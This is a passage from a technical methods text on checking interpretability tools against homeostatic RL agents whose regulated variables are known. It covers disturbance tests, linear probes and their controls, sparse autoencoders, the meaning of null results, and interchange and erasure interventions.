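Unfamiliar input isn't necessarily fatal, since all four networks in the modular agent also received the 20. But each network was rewarded for only one need, so training put less pressure on it to respond to the other gauges.

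In a cleaner version, the tester would turn off learning and clamp the level at values common in training, such as 4, 5 and 6, while shifting the other levels up and down. The tester would add these results to the answer key. The tester could then raise the clamp in steps towards 20 and record where control breaks down, as a separate measure of robustness.

Dulberg and colleagues' evidence that levels settle near their set points is incomplete because each published figure is an average over four levels and ten agents. Two levels at 7 and two at 3 would give the same average as four at 5, so a tester should report each level of each agent separately.

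### Which agents to accept

The rules in the table are for the same three-variable world. The thresholds are proposals, and testers should first check that a randomly moving agent fails them and a hand-written controller passes them.

| Check | A need passes if | A decoy passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 100 shifts of +2 | Stability is at least 4 | Stability is between 0.5 and 2 |
| 100 shifts of −2 | Stability is at least 4 | Stability is between 0.5 and 2 |
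| Set-point light changed from 3 to 7 | The level rises by at least 3 | The level changes by less than 1 |
| Both sets of shifts on new layouts | Stability is at least 4 | Stability is between 0.5 and 2 |

A stability of 4 means that the typical remaining gap is half the size of the shift. Allowing a gap this large is reasonable because even a good agent's levels fluctuate. If they vary around the set point with a standard deviation of 0.5, two fully recovered copies that fluctuate independently will differ by a mean square of 0.5. The highest stability the agent can reach is then the squared shift, 4, divided by 0.5, which is 8.

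An agent that ignores the light and always aims for 5 could pass every shift test, but the light test catches it. The tester should compare each agent with a copy whose light stays the same, so that ordinary drift isn't mistaken for a response to the light.

Testing on new layouts exposes agents that have memorized routes. Three stations can occupy the 25 squares in 13,800 ways, so the designer can easily keep 1,000 arrangements out of training. An agent that passes on familiar layouts but fails on new ones regulates its needs only in the layouts it was trained on. For such an agent, the answer key should state that limit, and the tester should score methods on recordings from familiar layouts.

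Every agent needs its own test, because agents trained in the same way can turn out differently. At one rate of need growth, 9 of Metoyer's 20 agents fell into the cycle of picking up and dropping the key. Large groups also help in estimating how reliable a training method is, since even when all 20 agents in a group succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extended down to 83%.

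Testers should fix the thresholds before they see how any interpretability method performs. Metoyer's experience supports this. One rule labelled agents as exploiting the reward if they repeated an action more than five times per episode, and it twice mislabelled agents that had learned nothing. Metoyer also wrote down predictions before each round of training, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses behind them were unsupported.

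An agent that fails can still be useful if the answer key lists what it does regulate, such as hydration alone or the total of hydration and energy. An agent that regulates nothing can serve as a negative control. When the results are ambiguous, for example with a stability of 2.5 in both directions, the tester should leave the agent out of the scoring and report how many agents they excluded. They could also train it for longer, but only if they give every other agent the same extra training. Otherwise, the agents most likely to fail would also have the most training, and a difference between their networks and the rest could come from the extra training or from whatever made them likely to fail.

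## Reading the variables out of the network: probes, unlabelled methods and null results

Once behavioural tests have shown which variables an agent regulates, the tester can look for them in the agent's network, usually with a probe. Probes are easy to train, but their results are also easy to misread. Hydration, for example, changes slowly, often appears in the network's input and correlates with the agent's behaviour, so a probe can predict it well without finding anything the agent learned.

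### How to train the probes

This procedure is for the three-variable world specified earlier, in which hydration and energy are the needs and salt is the decoy. The agent's network has one recurrent layer of 128 units.

The tester first records all 128 activations at each of the last 20 steps of every scripted episode, along with the true levels, the set points and the network's value estimate. Each set of activations should be paired with the levels at the time of the network's latest input. If the log is off by one step, the probe has to predict a change that hasn't reached the network yet.

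The tester then divides whole episodes, not individual steps, into training, validation and test sets. Neighbouring steps have almost the same hydration and activations, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can score well by memorizing the training step. The station positions and set-point lights also stay fixed throughout an episode, so a probe can use them to recognize which episode a step came from.

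The number of episodes matters more than the number of steps. A hundred episodes provide 2,000 sets of activations but only 100 independent starting levels, fewer than the 129 parameters of a linear probe on 128 units. Several thousand episodes would be safer, and at 30 steps each they take little computing time.

The probe predicts a variable as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Ridge regression chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimize

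Σ (y − w·h − b)² + α(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₂₈²)

Here y is the true value, h is the list of activations, and the first sum runs over all the training steps. The penalty α discourages large weights. Suppose two units always have the same activation in training. In ordinary regression, weights of 1 and 0 fit the training data exactly as well as weights of 1,000 and −999, but the second pair could give very inaccurate predictions if the units ever differed. Ridge regression gives the two units equal weights of about 0.5. The tester should first rescale all units to the same spread, so that the penalty applies equally to them, and then pick the α that works best on the second set of episodes.

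Each target needs its own probe, because success means something different for each.

The set point is the easiest variable to decode, since the light that signals it is in the input at every step. The level is harder, but a probe could still score well if the network only remembered an old gauge reading. Starting levels are spread evenly from 0 to 10, which gives a variance of 8.3, and 20 steps of drift add about 2.2. If we ignore the stations and the limits, the first reading alone would therefore explain about 79% of the variance in the level 20 steps later. A separate probe for the change in level since that reading shows whether the network has kept its estimate up to date. As with the moving set points discussed earlier, a probe can succeed on the error, which is the difference between the level and the set point, by doing the subtraction itself.

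Probing for drive is more revealing. In the scripted recordings, levels vary symmetrically around 5 and independently of the set points, so a squared error is uncorrelated with both the level and the set point. A linear probe given the exact levels and set points would therefore explain none of the variance in drive. If a linear probe on the activations predicts drive, the network has done at least some of the squaring.

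The value estimate is a check on the procedure. If the network computes it as a weighted sum of the same 128 activations, the probe should predict it almost perfectly, and a failure suggests a mistake in the recordings.

### False discoveries from slow drift

Two unrelated quantities that both change slowly will often appear correlated. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical study that linked activity in mouse brains to cryptocurrency prices. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons over 200 trials, with slowly drifting firing rates unrelated to the simulated behaviour. A standard significance test found a correlation in all 1,000 simulations. Several common remedies, including cross-validation, produced false positive rates of up to 100%.

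Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tested an analysis that neuroscientists had used to find neurons that encode the value of an action. It picked out 42% of simulated neurons that encoded such values, and the same percentage of simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted randomly. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, a later reply, agrees that slow fluctuations in both activity and value make a genuine correlation between the two hard to demonstrate.

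Hydration and the hidden state of a recurrent network both change slowly, so a probe for hydration can find a correlation between them even if they are unrelated. Harris defines a real connection as one that holds across repeated sessions with the same weights, which is another reason to test the probe on whole episodes that were left out of its training data.

Harris also recommends a test that suits these recordings. The tester pairs the activations from each episode with the hydration history of a different episode, retrains the probe and notes its score. Repeating this many times shows how well a probe can score when the activations and the hydration history are unrelated. The test needs at least five episodes, because five can be paired in 120 ways, and a simulation can supply thousands of episodes. The tester should keep each history intact, because shuffling individual steps would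 destroy the slow drift, and nearly any probe would then score higher on the real data than on the shuffled data.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found a second error that is easy to make with homeostatic agents. The standard analysis counted a neuron as encoding the value of one action if its activity correlated significantly with that value and not with the other action's value. A neuron that depended on both values could be counted if its correlation with one of them narrowly missed significance. Similarly, a unit that follows total drive might correlate significantly with thirst, just miss significance for hunger, and be labelled a "thirst unit". It is better to estimate the weights for both variables and test whether they differ.

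### What to compare each score with

A probe's score means little by itself, so the table lists five comparisons, each using the same episodes and the same kind of probe.

| Comparison | How to run it | What a similar score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Probe the current input, then all inputs since the last gauge reading | The network may only be passing on its input |
| Untrained network | Feed the same inputs to the same architecture with random weights | Training did not make the variable easier to read |
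| Elapsed time | Predict the variable from the step number and the time since the last reading | The variable follows a timetable |
| Decoy | Train the same probe for salt | The network carries needs and useless gauges alike |
| Shuffled labels | Swap whole histories between episodes | The score comes from drift or chance |

In the scripted recordings, the gauges are blank after the first step, so if a probe on the network predicts hydration better than a probe on the current input, the network must have some memory. A linear probe on the full input history is a stronger baseline because it can add the drift to the first reading. However, it can't capture the fact that "add" raises hydration only when the agent is standing on the hydration station, since that depends on a combination of two inputs. If the probe on the network also outperforms this baseline, the network has combined those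 inputs.

In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained agents to play the video game Pong with image-processing layers that kept their random starting weights. Two of three similar agents still reached expert scores, with only 7 and 11 active neurons out of 64 in the next layer. The random layers had evidently preserved the information the agents needed to play well.

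For memory, however, a clear advantage for the trained network 20 steps after the first gauge reading is good evidence of learning. If an untrained recurrent network kept 70% of its old state at each step, less than a thousandth of that reading would remain by then, and the ridge penalty makes such a faint trace hard to use. An advantage one step after a reading would be weaker evidence.

The control on elapsed time can follow *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which trained probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing a state's position in the chain. One control therefore shuffled the true labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it. For a homeostatic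 agent, the tester would shuffle hydration levels among episodes at the same step number, which preserves whatever time alone can predict and removes everything else.

The decoy is most useful for comparing the 20 agents that need a variable with the 10 for which it is the decoy. If probes read hydration equally well in both groups, rewarding agents for it did not affect how readable it became. The tester should treat each agent as one observation, because extra episodes from one agent don't show how much networks differ.

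### Control tasks and selectivity

Some probes are flexible enough to learn almost any labelling of the data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this using ELMo, a language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each distinct word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

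A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it could have learned nearly any labelling. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

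A homeostatic agent doesn't see words, but a tester can use the 25 squares of the grid instead. Each square gets a random number drawn from the recorded hydration levels, and the probe has to predict the number that belongs to the agent's current square. Because the target is a number, the tester needs a measure based on errors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses

error reduction = 1 − error on the real task / error on the control task

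If a probe is typically off by 0.6 on hydration and by 2.4 on the control, the reduction in error is 75%. The control in that paper was a random permutation of the targets, repeated ten times.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, but the measure can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That small gap made it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments ranked it best. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a network contains nothing that helps predict random labels. If a network clearly encodes each word's identity, a probe needs little capacity of its own to look up that word's label.

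The grid version has the same flaw. If a network encodes the agent's position well, the control becomes easier, which lowers the hydration probe's selectivity even though the hydration signal is no worse. Selectivity is therefore most useful for choosing among probes on one network, while the untrained and decoy comparisons are safer for comparing networks.

### What decoding has found in ForageWorld

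Simmons-Edler and colleagues report the most thorough decoding from a homeostatic-style agent. They recorded the 512 recurrent units of each trained network and used ridge regression to predict the agent's position relative to its starting point, training a separate probe for each interval into the past or future. They trained each probe on the first 75% of every episode and tested it on the remaining 25%, to prevent it from exploiting the similarity between neighbouring steps.

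The probes beat a baseline built from the agent's average displacement for positions up to 50 to 100 steps away in either direction. A single probe worked across many maps, and accuracy improved as the agents trained. Probes were somewhat more accurate on networks that had lost 90% of their weights than on full ones. Accuracy stayed at chance when the probes predicted position relative to the agent's own orientation.

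The extra position-prediction objective probably explains this success. It trained the network to make position predictable from the same 512 numbers that the probes used, and decoding fell to chance without this objective.

The result therefore provides little information about regulated variables. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports a probe for food, drink, energy or health. Such probes would be simple to train, but their success would be unsurprising because the network receives all four levels at every step. Probes for the hidden food and drink timers would be more informative.

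Such a study should hold out entire episodes, which avoids two problems with the 75/25 split. Even competent agents usually die before an episode reaches its limit, so the last quarter often contains the decline that led to death. A probe for health or food would train mostly on healthy stretches, with the decline appearing only in the test data. The map also stays the same throughout an episode, so the probe could learn that a particular area goes with low thirst.

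### Methods that receive no labels

A probe can find only the variables a researcher chooses to test for. Unlabelled methods use only the activations and return directions, groups or features, which a researcher must interpret. Testing these methods on a homeostatic agent could show whether the interpretation is right.

Johnson-Yu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent active sensing behaviors in artificial electric fish agents*, come closest to finding a regulated variable this way. Their agent swims in a simulated tank 60 centimetres square and emits electric pulses to locate food. Its observations include its own energy level, from 0 to 1. The reward favours eating and penalizes both starvation and overeating. Trained agents kept their energy slightly below the maximum.

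The researchers analysed the network's 64 recurrent units with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. When they coloured the results by energy, low-energy and high-energy states separated along the second component. Energy was also the best predictor of how often the agent pulsed, ahead of the agent's distance from food.

The separation shows that energy, or something correlated with it, accounts for a large share of the variation in the network, but not which of the two. Energy was in the input, so an untrained network might show a similar separation. Hungry agents also swam fast and full ones slowly, so the component could reflect speed. A tester could compare states in which the agent has different amounts of energy but moves at the same speed and is the same distance from food. Johnson-Yu and colleagues call their results preliminary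 and report no controls of this kind.

Clustering sorts units into groups instead of finding directions. Shuvaev and colleagues used it on a recurrent network of 40 units that learned to predict rewards and punishments. Each trial lasted 20 steps, with a cue on steps 6 to 9 and the outcome on steps 15 and 16. The motivation input was +1 throughout trials that could bring a reward and −1 throughout trials that could bring a punishment. The researchers averaged each unit's activity over six types of trial, from large punishment to large reward, and clustered the units by how similar their averages were.

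Two large groups of units emerged, one more active in reward trials and the other in punishment trials. Units tended to excite their own group and inhibit the other. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that this wiring maintains the network's expectation between the cue and the outcome. They found similar opposing groups among 149 neurons recorded from three mice.

These groups probably reflect expected reward more than need. The network received the motivation signal at every step, so it had to remember the cue but not the motivation. Expected reward and need are also hard to separate in this task, because the correlation between motivation and outcome is 0.77 if all six outcomes are equally common. And any network whose units mostly follow a single number will have two opposed groups, since some units rise with that number and others fall. The groups would be easier to interpret in a homeostatic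 agent whose hunger and expected reward vary independently.

Dulberg and colleagues' modular agent could be used to test clustering directly. A tester would mix together the units of its four networks, one for each need, and give the clustering algorithm only their activity. The connections should be hidden because the networks aren't connected to each other, which would reveal the correct grouping. If the networks are equal in size, two units grouped at random come from the same network about a quarter of the time, and a useful algorithm should do much better. Some mistakes would be understandable, since all four networks receive the same inputs.

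Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, also applied clustering to reinforcement learning agents. They trained the agents on small grid worlds while encouraging sparse, local connections. Their algorithm found separate modules for moving along different axes, and they checked the modules' functions by editing the weights. Because the training encouraged modules, the result doesn't imply that agents trained without that encouragement have them. So a method that finds no separate hunger module in a single-network agent may be correct.

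### Testing a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder turns each set of activations into a longer list of features. Training minimizes

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

so the features have to reproduce the original activations while few are active at once. The hope is that each feature will then follow one meaningful quantity. Researchers can check that hope only if they know which quantities the network contains.

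*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* did this in 2026 for an agent trained partly by reinforcement learning. The agent sorts objects into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. The researchers looked for features that corresponded to eight concepts: the four shapes the agent could choose and the four buckets it could use. They kept a feature if its concept applied at least 80% of the time the feature was active. For 89% of the decisions that involved a concept, at least one of its features was active.

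That score does not reflect the many false alarms. The selected features for each bucket caught every case of the agent using it, but when any of them was active, the agent was using that bucket only 51% of the time. Each feature made few mistakes, but the features made them in different cases, so the mistakes added up. The autoencoder was also helped by a training term for reproducing the agent's action preferences, because all eight concepts describe parts of an action. The hidden rule was not among the eight, although individual features matched moves that made sense under one rule or the other.

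Several recent papers apply sparse autoencoders to robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Developers usually train these policies to copy demonstrations rather than to maximise reward, but the scoring problem is similar. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on activations from 500 robot runs and looked for features associated with success or failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) has a similar aim. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) scores features against events extracted from the robot's behaviour without using the autoencoder. Scoring features independently in this way is also right for homeostatic agents, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a sparse autoencoder for one.

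A fair test of a sparse autoencoder has to allow for the limits on what its features can represent. They can't be negative, so one feature can represent thirst or overhydration but not an error that runs from −4 to 4. The sparsity penalty also discourages features that are always active. Since an agent always has some level of hydration, the autoencoder may split that level into "low", "middle" and "high" features. Before seeing any results, the tester could therefore set a limit of three features per variable, then use a small probe to predict each variable from its features.

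The tester should choose features on one set of episodes and score them on another. If an autoencoder has 2,048 features that are all unrelated to hydration, the best of them will still have a correlation of about 0.35 with hydration by chance over 100 independent episodes.

Comparisons with random baselines matter as much for sparse autoencoders as for probes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activations, versions with partly random features did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing behaviour. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025)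 found that autoencoders can get similar interpretability scores on trained networks and on networks with random weights.

The outcome also depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in these weights, matched their features as well as possible, and found features in each that the other lacked. A tester should train several autoencoders from different starting weights and report how many learn a feature for hydration.

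An ordinary probe helps to show whether a failure comes from the autoencoder or the network. If a probe on all 128 units predicts the change in hydration well but no small set of autoencoder features does, the autoencoder has failed to isolate a signal that the network contains. If the probe fails too, the problem may be in the network.

### What it means to find nothing

If an agent has passed the disturbance tests for hydration but the probe finds nothing, the tester should first check how faint a signal the probe could have detected. One way is to add an artificial signal to the recorded activations, a fixed pattern across the 128 units multiplied by hydration, and weaken it until the probe misses it. A probe that misses even a strong artificial signal has too little data or too heavy a penalty. If hydration barely varied in the recordings, the range problem described earlier is the likely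 cause.

Even if the probe is sensitive enough, the null result cannot mean that the shift in hydration left the network's activations unchanged, because the agent passed the behavioural test. To pass, it had to choose different moves after a shift than it made without one. The network computes those moves from its activations, so the shift must have changed the activations. The gauge showed the new level only once, and the station could be eight moves away, so the network also had to keep some trace of the shift until the agent got there.

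But that trace could be something other than a hydration level, such as a plan to visit the station and press "add" four times. It could also be much coarser than a level. For example, an agent could have only two memory states, "drink" and "rest". Hydration rises by one when it drinks and falls by one when it rests. A sensor then shows whether the level is below 5, and the agent switches to "drink" if it is and to "rest" if it isn't. This agent stores only one bit but corrects every deficit and every surplus.

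A probe's score could greatly overstate how much a network stores about a variable's level. If levels are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a probe can explain 75% of their variance even when the network stores only whether the level is above or below 5. Scoring the probe separately on levels below 5 and levels above 5 would test whether the network stores more than that.

This small agent also illustrates the good regulator theorem. In 1970 the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. If that were true in a strong sense, a method that found no model of hydration in a good regulator would always be wrong. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that the original proof doesn't establish the claim in its title, and they prove a different version.

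The definition of a good regulator starts with every pairing of an agent's internal state and a state of its environment. An observer marks some pairings as good, for example those with hydration between 3 and 6. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set of good pairings is closed, meaning that a system that starts in it never leaves. For the two-state agent, one such set pairs "drink" with hydration levels 3 and 4, and "rest" with levels 5 and 6.

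The observer can then assign beliefs to the agent. When the agent's state is "drink", it "believes" hydration is 3 or 4. After it drinks, the level must be 4 or 5. If the sensor shows that the level is below 5, it must be 4, which fits the belief for "drink". Otherwise it must be 5, which fits the belief for "rest". The beliefs always update consistently with the evidence and imply that the goal is met. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can do this for any good regulator in a deterministic world with discrete time steps, and only for good regulators.

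However, the model may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has one internal state and keeps a door open. Under the theorem, an observer can assign it the belief that the door is in one of its acceptable positions, but that belief never changes. The homeostatic counterpart is an agent that only drinks, from a source that always fills hydration to exactly 5. The comparison with replayed moves already rules this agent out as a regulator, since hydration recovers regardless of the agent's state. Even for less trivial agents, Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer chooses the interpretation and that the same agent usually allows many. A tester therefore can't use the theorem to work out what a probe ought to find.

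Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something stronger about a narrower class of agents. Their agents receive a goal as an input and can achieve many different goals, including sequences of up to n subgoals. If such an agent always succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, its choices reveal the probabilities with which each action changes the world. An algorithm can extract them by offering the agent pairs of incompatible goals and noting which one it pursues. For a transition with true probability P, the estimate is off by at most

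√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.37 for sequences of 5 subgoals and 0.11 for sequences of 50. An agent that can handle longer tasks must therefore have a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's goals concern only the next step, nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

This result avoids the doorstop problem, but it doesn't apply to most homeostatic agents, because they pursue one standing goal. The set-point lights give them a few alternative targets, not long sequences of subgoals. The proof also assumes that the agent can see the full state of the world, which it can't when the gauges are blank. And it guarantees that the agent has a model of how the world changes, but not that the current hydration level is stored in any particular layer or in a form that a linear probe could read.

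In ForageWorld, removing the position-prediction objective reduced performance on the large map but had little effect on the agents' movement patterns, even though a linear probe could no longer decode their position. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that the network could not encode position from reward alone. That may be right, but a linear probe can't establish it, because the network might have encoded position nonlinearly or relied on landmarks and recent turns instead. A small nonlinear probe, checked for selectivity, could test the first possibility, and separate probes for distance to the nearest lake or predator could test parts of the second.

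If a method finds no hydration signal, a tester can count that as a failure of the method only after showing that the network contains a signal it should have found. The evidence is clearest when the agent passes the disturbance tests and its activations predict hydration on new episodes better than the untrained network and the other controls do. If no probe has found a readable signal, the tester should enter "unknown" in the answer key.

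## Changing the network's activations to test whether a variable is used

A probe may read salt accurately from an agent's network even though salt has no effect on the agent's moves. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) similarly found that a probe's high accuracy on a grammatical property did not mean that a language model used that property to predict words. To find out whether a network uses a variable, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

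Homeostatic agents allow unusually precise predictions for such tests. Suppose an agent has enough energy, and a tester edits its network so that it treats energy as 2 too low. If the edit changes the signal the network uses, the agent should head for food and eat until it has made up the imposed error of 2, although its true energy is then 2 too high. It should still drink as much as its hydration requires. An edit that merely disrupts the network might send the agent to the food by chance, but is unlikely to make it eat exactly the predicted amount.

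The procedures below are proposals for the three-variable world, based on methods that researchers have so far tried only on other kinds of network.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention copies part of a network's activations from one situation, the source, into another, the target. If the copied part encodes only the agent's energy level, the agent in the target situation should act as though it had the energy level from the source.

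For example, two copies of the same trained agent stand in the centre of the five-by-five grid. Food is two squares to the left and water two squares to the right. Every set point is 5, the gauges are blank, and drift is small enough to ignore. The target agent has energy 5 and hydration 4. The source agent has energy 3, hydration 5 and a different salt level from the target.

Without the intervention, the target agent should walk right and press "add" twice, since each press adds 0.5. Copying in the source's energy should make the target's network treat energy as 3 and hydration as 4. Correcting energy would then lower the summed squared errors by 4, and correcting hydration would lower them by 1, so the agent should go to the food first, press "add" four times, then cross to the water and press it twice.

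| Copied from the source | First stop | "Add" at food | "Add" at water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Water | 0 | 2 |
| Energy | Food | 4 | 2 |
| The whole hidden state | Food | 4 | 0 |
| Salt | Water | 0 | 2 |
| A random part, with a change of the same size | Water | 0 | 2 |

The trip to the water matters as much as the trip to the food, because if the agent eats but never drinks, the edit has copied the source's hydration as well as its energy. Copying the whole hidden state tests the procedure itself. The agent has no other memory, so if that copy fails, the tester has probably made a mistake.

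The random control needs a correction for size. Four random directions out of 128 account for only about 18% of the distance between two hidden states on average (the square root of 4/128), so copying them changes the hidden state less than copying the energy signal. Scaling the change up corrects this but may produce activations the network never has in normal use. Copying the salt signal is a better control, since salt varies as widely as energy and the network encounters all its values.

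The tester should also score only pairs in which the edit is predicted to change the agent's move. If the predicted move is the same with and without the edit in 70% of pairs, an edit that does nothing scores 70%.

### Searching for the part to copy

The energy signal may involve many units that also respond to other things. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks to output as many symbols as they had just received. In a network of 20 units, two units closely followed the count, but copying both units' activations produced the predicted output in only 39.9% of trials. Copying the activation along a single learned direction across all the units of a 20-unit network produced it in 82.6%.

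To find such directions, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search. It rotates the activations into new coordinates, copies some of those coordinates from the source, and rotates the result back:

h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Q h_target + D Q h_source]

Here h is the list of activations, Q is the rotation, I is the identity matrix, and D selects the coordinates to copy.

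To look for energy in the network's activations, the tester collects several thousand pairs of moments and works out which move the target agent should make in each pair if it had the source's energy. The search then adjusts Q so that the edited network makes those moves as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score is the share of new pairs in which the edited network behaves as predicted. The tester must choose how many coordinates to copy, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this number too.

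The tester can get the predictions from the agent itself by setting its real energy level to 3 and its hydration to 4, showing it both on the gauges, and recording what it does. These predictions are fairer than a hand-written controller's, because a real agent regulates imperfectly and would sometimes deviate from the controller for reasons unrelated to the edit.

Geiger and colleagues tested their method on a network that had learned to compare two pairs of objects and report whether both pairs matched or both differed. The search found coordinates that gave the predicted result in every trial, whereas the best groups of individual units gave it in 73% of trials. On untrained networks, the search failed when the network was small but began to succeed when the hidden layer had orders of magnitude more units than the 16 inputs. A tester should therefore run the same search on an untrained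 copy of the agent.

A successful edit can still be misleading in a trained network, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed in language models. Suppose the activations of a hungry and a sated agent differ by 2 along one direction, but no later computation uses it. Changing the activations along a second direction would send the agent to the food, but both agents have the same value along it. The search may choose the direction halfway between these two. Copying the hungry agent's value along that direction into the sated agent changes the activations by 1 along each original direction, so the sated agent heads for the food, although neither direction normally makes it do so.

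Scoring only the next move makes this illusion easy to produce. The agent's network turns 128 activations into seven action scores and one value estimate. If those outputs are weighted sums, at least 120 independent directions have no effect on the current move. Many of them will affect later moves through the recurrent layer, so scoring the whole trip is a stricter test. The tester can also remove from the chosen direction any component that no later computation uses, then repeat the edit. The edit will still work with a genuine energy direction but fail with an illusory one, because the activations along what remains of the illusory direction are the same in both agents, so copying them changes nothing.

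Copying can also combine values that never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If a network's normal states fill a circle of radius 1, combining the horizontal position of the circle's rightmost point with the vertical position of its topmost point gives a state 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. Some of these abnormal states are harmless, but others activate pathways that are normally inactive, and the behaviour may then match the prediction for the wrong reason. In a homeostatic environment, the tester can set the agent's energy to 3 and its hydration to 4, then check how closely the edited activations resemble the ones this state produces.

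### Telling an edit to the level from an edit to the error

In the example above, copying an energy level of 3 has the same effect as copying an energy error of 2, because both agents have a set point of 5. The two copies can have different effects when the set points differ. Suppose the target agent has energy 5 and a set point of 5, while the source agent has energy 4 and a set point of 3, for an error of −1.

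| Copied from the source | Resulting error in the target | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 5 − 4 = 1 | Add twice |
| Error | −1 | Remove twice |
| Set point | 3 − 5 = −2 | Remove four times |
| Level and set point | 3 − 4 = −1 | Remove twice |

The level and the error now predict opposite actions. But copying the error has the same effect as copying the level and the set point together, so removing twice doesn't show that the network has computed an error.

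Geiger and colleagues dealt with a similar ambiguity by running a second search inside the coordinates they had found. In the matching task, the signal for "these two objects are the same" could not be split into signals for the individual objects, so the network had computed the relation. In a language model that judged whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal", the apparent signal for the relation split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The tester would search the agent's supposed error signal for a smaller part that makes the agent add twice when copied alone. If such a part exists, the network stores the level and set point separately.

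However, the search shouldn't be too flexible. When Grant, Goodman and McClelland allowed any reversible linear transformation instead of only rotations, two different descriptions of the same networks each scored above 95%. One description had a single running difference, and the other had two separate counts. Deciding between them is much like deciding whether an agent stores its error or stores its level and set point separately.

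### Erasing what a linear probe can read

Erasure removes a variable from the activations instead of changing its value. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a formula that removes all linearly readable information about a set of categories while changing the activations as little as possible. The formula also accepts numbers such as hydration, and for a single number it reduces to

h′ = h − (ẑ − z̄) × Cov(h, ẑ) / Var(ẑ)

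where ẑ is the prediction of an ordinary linear probe, fitted without a penalty on its weights, and z̄ is its average. If a unit's activation rises by 0.2 for each unit of predicted hydration, and the probe currently predicts 2 below average, erasure raises that activation by 0.4. A new linear probe on the edited activations can then do no better than always guessing the average.

The tester should fit the formula to the scripted recordings, where the levels are independent of each other and of the set points. In normal behaviour, hydration follows its set point so closely that erasing one would remove most of the other. During the test, the erasure has to run at every step because each new gauge reading restores the information about hydration.

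If the network reads hydration linearly, its estimate will now always be the average level, 5, so the agent's response should depend on the set-point light. When the light signals 5, the agent should ignore real shortages. When it signals 7, the network will compute a constant shortage of 2, so the agent should keep adding until hydration reaches its limit of 10. When it signals 3, the agent should keep removing until hydration reaches 0. Energy regulation should continue as before, and erasing salt should change nothing. This pattern would be much better evidence than a fall in reward, which almost any damage to the network could cause.

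Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, show that removing many directions from a network's activations can sharply lower its accuracy, whatever those directions encode. They erased grammatical relations from BERT, which had predicted 94.1% of words correctly. An older erasure method removed 779 directions and lowered accuracy to 8.7%, but removing 779 random directions lowered it further, to 4.7%, so the first result was not evidence that BERT used the grammatical information. LEACE removed only 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% for 41 random ones.

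They also gave the erased information back as explicit labels. Accuracy returned to 96.6% after LEACE but only 87.1% after the older method, which had evidently removed other useful information too. In the homeostatic agent, the tester could add the true hydration level back along the direction that the formula removed. If the agent then regulates hydration again, it had stopped because the level was missing.

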